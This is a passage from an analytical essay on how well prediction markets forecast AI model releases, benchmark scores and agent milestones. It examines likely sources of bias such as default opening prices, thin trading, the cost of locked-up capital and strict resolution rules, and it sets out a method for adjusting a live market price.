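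Missing outcomes are more likely to be noes than yeses, at least for achievements a company would announce. If an AI had passed the best human on Codeforces in 2025, the news would be easy to find. The true count may therefore be closer to nine late against two than to four late against seven. Still, the case for counting all five missing outcomes as late is weak. The question on out-forecasting Metaculus, priced at 60%, had a fallback that depended on the creator's judgment. Manifold's *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log*, which required a demonstration, gave 2025 a less than 20% chance.

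The last row of the table uses the latest dated forecast made at least a week before each outcome, which reverses the direction of the errors. By 12 July 2025 traders expected GPT-5 in mid-August, so its release on 7 August was early. By late October they expected a FrontierMath score below 35%, and by 9 July they gave Olympiad gold only a 38% chance. GPT-6 can also be counted in this row, because the Manifold price on 9 May 2026 implied a median release date in mid-October. Only DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 still came later than expected.

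Some of that reversal is real, since traders did turn pessimistic about FrontierMath and the Olympiad during 2025. But some comes from the method, because choosing the snapshot date based on when the event happened makes even a perfect crowd look too cautious. The earliest forecasts don't have this problem, so their count of four against two is better. Early prices may run high on all subjects, though, which would bias that count the other way.

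### Releases, tests and agents

All three countable releases were late, and both countable agent milestones were early. If three late and two early results were spread at random over these five events, they would divide this neatly by type one time in ten. GPT-6 will break the pattern once it can be counted.

A sign test also treats a delay of two days the same as a delay of eleven months. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 came out at about the 60th and 64th percentiles of the release dates implied by market prices, so they were only slightly late. GPT-5 is the only release in the table that came much later than the crowd expected. The evidence that forecasters expect AI models too soon therefore comes largely from one model, and the forecast for GPT-6 was wrong by a similar amount in the other direction.

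Yes-or-no questions about agents are more likely to resolve early because one success in many attempts is enough. Both questions that resolved early were of this kind. Questions about an agent's average performance might resolve differently. The only one in this set, on the best bot's share of the top forecasters' score, still needs a confirmed value.

The evidence on test scores comes from more questions, and on balance it suggests that crowds expected too little progress. Prieto found this in the tournament, and in the AI Digest survey only one of five technical benchmarks came in clearly below the median forecast. The main exception is FrontierMath in early 2025, when forecasters had just seen o3's jump and seem to have expected more jumps like it.

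## Why the crowd's dates slip, and how to correct a live forecast

GPT-5, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 all came out after the crowd's median date, but that would happen one time in eight even with an unbiased crowd. A proposed cause is therefore more convincing if it also predicts something else, such as which platforms show the error or when it appears while a question is open.

### New markets start at 50%

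On Manifold, a question's creator sets the opening probability, and most leave it at the default of 50%. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,272 Manifold questions about outside events such as elections, sport and technology releases. About 90% opened at 50%, but only 42% resolved yes.

| When the price was read | Average price minus share resolving yes |
|---|---|
| At the opening | 7.6 points |
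| After one day | 5.5 points |
| After seven days, if still open | 6.5 points |
| Halfway through the market's life | 2.7 points |
| One day before the close | 0.2 points |

The last two readings depend on the actual closing date, so they probably understate the excess. In the first three, the excess remained after a week of trading. AI questions resolve yes less often than most questions, so an AI question still at its default price would be about 18 points too high on average.

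The default opening price doesn't fully explain why crowds expected GPT-5 too soon. If it did, forecasts would be too high on every subject, mostly in the first days, and only on sites that have an opening price. Metaculus has none, yet its crowd expected the release 10 or 11 months too early. Manifold's 62% for a release before 2025 was also above the default, so traders must have bid it up.

### Company plans and rumours

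People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Outside observers are usually less optimistic because they look at how similar tasks went. Chen and colleagues tested whether this holds on Manifold, using 6,150 questions that people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday.

Trading mostly didn't correct the overpricing of people's own goals. In the first day, other users lowered the price of questions about these goals by only 0.8 points on average, compared with 4.5 points for outside events. A personal goal priced at 50% a week before the close came true 39% of the time, while an outside event at the same price came true 48% of the time. Traders did not overprice questions about things the person didn't want, such as falling ill.

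A company's planned release date resembles a personal goal, because whoever states it controls the outcome and knows more than the traders. This is only an analogy, though, since Chen and colleagues count technology releases as outside events, and the prices of those were nearly right by the end.

Closer evidence comes from 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) compared questions about a single company or person with questions about broad measures such as stock indices. At every price level, yes prices on the single-name questions were higher than the share that resolved yes. One such question was whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Yes traded at about 70 cents until friends of his stepson, who knew the family's plans, started buying no.

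Most questions about OpenAI's or xAI's next model would belong in the single-name group. But traders who accepted standing offers on such questions lost only about 2 cents a contract on average. That average includes well-informed traders and people who bought "no", so the typical "yes" buyer may have overpaid by more. Even so, a general preference for "yes" is probably a better explanation for forecasts a few points too high than for those 20 or 30 points too high.

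To test whether traders trust launch rumours too much, a researcher could record the market price just before each report of an upcoming launch and again a week later. Suppose twenty reports each raise a price from 40% to 60%. If the higher price is right, about 12 of the launches will happen on time. If only eight do, the traders would have done better to ignore the reports. The researcher has to include reports that proved right, such as the leak that raised the market price for GPT-5.5 the day before its release, as well as those that led someone to pay 80% for DeepSeek V4 in March.

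### The LK-99 superconductor

In July 2023, researchers claimed that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, at room temperature and normal pressure. Known superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure, so this would have been a major discovery in physics. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) reports that Manifold's price rose into the 40s, and that Polymarket and Kalshi reached the 40s to 50s. By late August, prices had fallen to 5–10%. Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) resolved no.

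Astral Codex Ten argues that the high prices were a mistake, not just bad luck, because better information was available at the time. The best physicists the column's author knew were very sceptical. Well-known forecasters and leaderboard record holders made the biggest bets on no, and nobody comparable seemed to be among the biggest buyers of yes. The author had also bet on no, so the argument isn't only hindsight.

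A month earlier, though, the same author had been more impressed with the markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, published on 31 July, called LK-99 a difficult question "without an obvious prior". The author was reassured that two large markets were within one percentage point of each other. Their agreement turned out to mean little, presumably because traders on both sites were reading the same exciting news.

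The excitement also brought new people to Manifold, which told its investors that LK-99 was its largest growth event so far, with 277,000 unique visitors in 30 days. Not everyone who bet on yes was making a forecast. One trader who was still buying yes near the end said on Manifold that they were "trying to will this into reality".

The LK-99 episode shows that hype can push up prices on play-money and real-money sites at the same time. It is weaker evidence about delays, because a late AI model usually comes out eventually, whereas more time would not have made LK-99 a superconductor.

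### Thin trading

With few traders, a bad price can last a long time. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi in which randomly placed trades moved Manifold's prices for weeks, especially in markets with fewer traders. But thin trading doesn't by itself make prices too high. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly questions on COVID-19 that averaged only $8,000 of trading. According to Asterisk, a week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000, and the question resolved yes.

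If thin trading were the only problem, questions with few traders would have bigger errors in both directions, but their average signed error would be no higher than that of heavily traded questions. A higher average would mean that something else, such as the default price, had pushed the forecasts up and too few traders had corrected them.

Thin trading can't explain the crowd's error on LK-99, since Manifold's market drew about 6,600 traders. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that accuracy improved with trading volume up to about 10,000 mana but not beyond, and that most of the improvement came from the first 1,000.

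### The cost of betting on no

Buying "no" on a distant event ties up the money until the question resolves. For months in 2025, "no" shares on Polymarket's question about whether Jesus Christ would return that year cost around 96 cents, so the site showed about a 4% chance that he would. Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that a buyer at that price would earn about 4.2%, but only by locking up the money for most of a year. Traders could have been almost certain of the outcome and still decided the bet wasn't worthwhile.

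A simple calculation shows how far this can distort a price. Let *p* be the true probability, *r* the yearly return that traders want and *t* the time to settlement in years. They will buy yes only below *p* / (1 + *rt*), and they will buy no only if the yes price is above 1 − (1 − *p*) / (1 + *rt*). Between those two prices, nobody has a reason to trade. For a question that settles in a year, with traders who want a 5% return, the ranges are:

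| True probability | Lowest price nobody corrects | Highest price nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 90.5% |

A long shot can therefore stay priced at nearly twice its true probability, but the price of a likely event can't stay much too high and, if anything, will be too low. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports a similar result from a fuller model, where an event with a true chance of 5% in two years trades at about 11%. The effect almost disappears when the deadline is near. With 19 days left, as in the DeepSeek V4 forecast for 31 March, an event with a true chance of 5% could stay no higher than about 5.2%.

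If locked-up money is the cause, the excess should appear mainly at low prices and distant deadlines. It should shrink where a site pays interest, as Kalshi does on traders' balances and Polymarket does on some long-dated positions. It shouldn't appear on Metaculus, because forecasters there don't stake anything. Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount for locked-up money from Polymarket contracts whose outcome was nearly certain. Such contracts tended to be cheaper the further away settlement was, and correcting for the discount removed 48–88% of that effect.

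Play money has a similar drawback. According to Astral Codex Ten, top performers in a tournament that gave each trader $1,000 in play money favoured questions that would resolve soon, so that they could reinvest their winnings.

Long shots can be overpriced for reasons other than locked-up money. Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, found the favourite–longshot bias on Kalshi too. Some buyers may like long odds, which could make a 5% price on an AI launch too high even with a week left, when the cost of locking up money could not.

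### Rules stricter than the headline

The title of Manifold's LK-99 question was about whether the result would "replicate", but under the creator's rules, another group getting the same doubtful data wouldn't have been enough. Somebody had to demonstrate convincingly that the material had no electrical resistance, expelled magnetic fields and went through a phase change. Polymarket's headline was "Is the Room-Temp Superconductor real?", but its rules, as copied on the wiki page *Polymarket*, required at least two independent replications by the end of 2023.

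Comparing prices on questions with different rules shows whether traders have read the rules. The two markets that agreed within a point on 31 July were probably Manifold's and Polymarket's. If so, traders gave nearly the same probability to one convincing demonstration by the end of 2024 as to two replications by the end of 2023. The second should have been noticeably less likely, which suggests that many traders were betting on the headline without reading the rules.

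Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) had a crowd forecast of 10% and resolved no. Forecasters do seem to have noticed this question's stricter rule, which counted only the first attempt. The lower forecast isn't evidence that Metaculus had a wiser crowd, since according to Astral Codex Ten its forecasts otherwise looked like everyone else's.

Another test is to rescore each miss using only the question's headline. If the event happened on time and only the rules prevented a yes, the crowd predicted the event correctly but misjudged the question's wording. By this test, traders who expected a yes on Polymarket's Olympiad question would be right, but the early GPT-5 forecasts would still be wrong, because OpenAI released nothing called GPT-5 before August 2025.

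So the default price, thin trading, locked-up money and strict rules don't explain the GPT-5 error. Forecasters may have put too much faith in what they heard about OpenAI's plans or made a reasonable guess that turned out wrong, and one release isn't enough evidence to tell which.

### Adjusting a live price

Suppose the invented company Arbor is working on Arbor 3, and traders give it a 60% chance of release within 60 days. A reader who wants to know whether to believe that figure could go through these steps:

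1. **Read the rules.** A reader who thinks a launch has a 60% chance, and that nine in ten such launches would satisfy the rules, should forecast 54%. If traders have already allowed for this, the price needs no further cut.
2. **Check the trading and the price history.** Look at how many people have traded, how recently, and what the price was a week ago and before the latest rumour. On Manifold, a price near 50% in a new market with only a few trades may be just the default.
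3. **Convert the deadline into a wait.** With a constant daily chance, 60% within 60 days implies a median wait of 45 days. If Arbor's last four models each took at least eight months and Arbor 2 came out only three months ago, traders need good evidence for such a short wait.
4. **Find the base rate.** Use earlier questions of the same type and with a similar time to the deadline. A question about a launch within 60 days should be compared with other 60-day launch questions, not with questions on whether AI will cause a disaster this decade.
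5. **Adjust.** Take a weighted average of the price and the base rate, with more weight on the price if the market is busy and has been open for a while.

For Arbor 3, take a weight of 0.7 for the price and 0.3 for the 31.8% base rate of Manifold's AI questions:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 31.8% = 42% + 9.54% ≈ 51.5%

These weights are illustrative and would need testing before use on a real question. The base rate is also rough. In the same data, 24.4% of questions tagged "ai-safety" resolved yes, compared with 36.8% of those tagged "technical-ai-timelines". With those rates, the answer would be 49.3% or 53.0%.

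The weighted average also pulls every forecast towards 31.8%, so it raises any forecast below that. A launch that traders put at 5% would go up to 13%. Long shots already tend to be overpriced, so the adjustment would make that forecast worse.

### Fitting the weights and testing them

The weights should come from older questions. Let *P* be the price at a fixed snapshot, *Y* the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), *b* the base rate and *w* the weight on the price. The adjusted forecast is *b* + *w*(*P* − *b*), and the weight that gives the lowest Brier score on the older questions is:

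*w* = sum of (*P* − *b*)(*Y* − *b*) / sum of (*P* − *b*)²

For example, suppose three invented questions had prices of 60%, 70% and 20%, only the second resolved yes, and the base rate was 30%. The numerator is −0.09 + 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.22 and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.26, so *w* is about 0.85. A real estimate would need far more than three questions. If the older prices had been perfectly calibrated, *w* would be close to 1 and new prices would need no correction.

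The next step is to apply the fitted weight, unchanged, to questions that opened later and check whether the adjusted forecasts have a lower Brier score than the raw prices. The base rate also has to come from the older questions. The 31.8% comes from data collected in 2026, so using it to predict questions from 2025 would partly mean using their own answers.

Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Manifold. They fitted a correction to markets that people had created and resolved before 2025, then applied it to later ones. Their correction was a curve that translates each price into a new probability, and it treated personal goals separately. These are the Brier scores for 1,315 later questions about outside events:

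| Forecast | One day after opening | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| Raw price | 0.183 | 0.062 |
| Corrected price | 0.183 | 0.061 |
| Base rate alone | 0.243 | 0.246 |

The correction made almost no difference, although prices after one day had been 5.5 points too high on average across the whole sample. One reason is that subtracting 5.5 points from every forecast would lower the Brier score by only about 0.003, close to the largest improvement that the test's margin of error allows.

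The base rate alone did much worse than the market price, even when the market had been trading for only a day. Using it as one input could still help, but this result is evidence against giving it much weight. But the test covered all subjects, and it selected the older markets by resolution date instead of deadline. A test on AI questions alone could give a different result.

### When the correction makes a forecast worse

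Applying a discount learned from late releases to a benchmark question can make the forecast much less accurate. GPT-5 took 29 months instead of the expected 18, DeepSeek V4 took 43 days instead of 32, and GPT-5.5 took seven days instead of five. These waits were roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times the crowd's median. A forecaster might conclude from them that AI moves at about 70% of the expected speed, and cut every forecast gain in test scores by 30%.

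The AI Digest survey shows what would have happened in 2025:

| Test | Start | Median forecast | After a 30% cut in the gain | Outcome | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 83.1% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 35.2% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 5.5 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 49.4% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 23.2 points |
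| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 53.9% | 82% | 20 points | 28.1 points |

The cut would have made the forecast more accurate on one test and less accurate on the other three. The OSWorld forecast was already too low, and the cut would have nearly doubled its error.

The weighted average has the same weakness on yes-or-no questions. In December 2023 it would have lowered the 62% chance of GPT-5 before 2025 to 53%, cutting the squared error from 0.38 to 0.28. But in January 2025 it would have lowered the 77% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad to 63%, raising the squared error from 0.05 to 0.13.

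Even on one subject, different crowds can need different corrections. In a review quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Jacob Steinhardt examined two years of AI benchmark forecasts. He concluded that Metaculus' crowd was well calibrated, that a group of superforecasters probably expected too little progress, and that forecasters on another site, Hypermind, expected far too little on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that errors also differed by subject in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices on political questions were persistently too close to 50%, while those on short-range weather questions were too far from it.

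### When to leave the price alone

Traders can also learn from their misses, and a correction based on their old forecasts will then be too large. Suppose a crowd used to give launches a 60% chance of happening on schedule, when only 45% did. After losing money for a year, it now gives them 45%. A reader who still subtracts 15 points will forecast 30%, which is 15 points too low.

There are signs of such learning about AI. In Manifold's monthly GPT-5 series, prices in April 2025 were only about one point too high on average, after being far too high in 2023 and 2024. Traders also have a reason to learn, since anyone who knows that launches are overpriced can make money by buying "no" until the overpricing is gone. After LK-99, a post on Astral Codex Ten expressed hope that markets would improve as over-eager traders lost money to better-informed ones.

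Overpricing doesn't always shrink over time. Bartlett and O'Hara report that Kalshi's traders kept overpaying for yes contracts as the exchange grew. On Manifold, Chen and colleagues found that personal goals were overpriced relative to outside events by 3.1 points in markets from 2021 to 2023, and by 4.2 points in markets from 2024 to 2026. An exciting story can also bring in thousands of new traders who haven't yet learned from losing money.

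The best check is the most recent set of comparable questions whose deadlines have passed. If their average signed error is close to zero, the price needs no adjustment. But detecting a small bias takes many questions. If the error on a single question typically varies by 45 points, it takes about 320 independent questions for an average excess of 5 points to be twice its standard error. No set of AI release questions is nearly that large when each launch is counted only once. The price is therefore usually a better forecast than an adjusted one if the market is busy, has been open for some time, and has rules that match what traders seem to be betting on.
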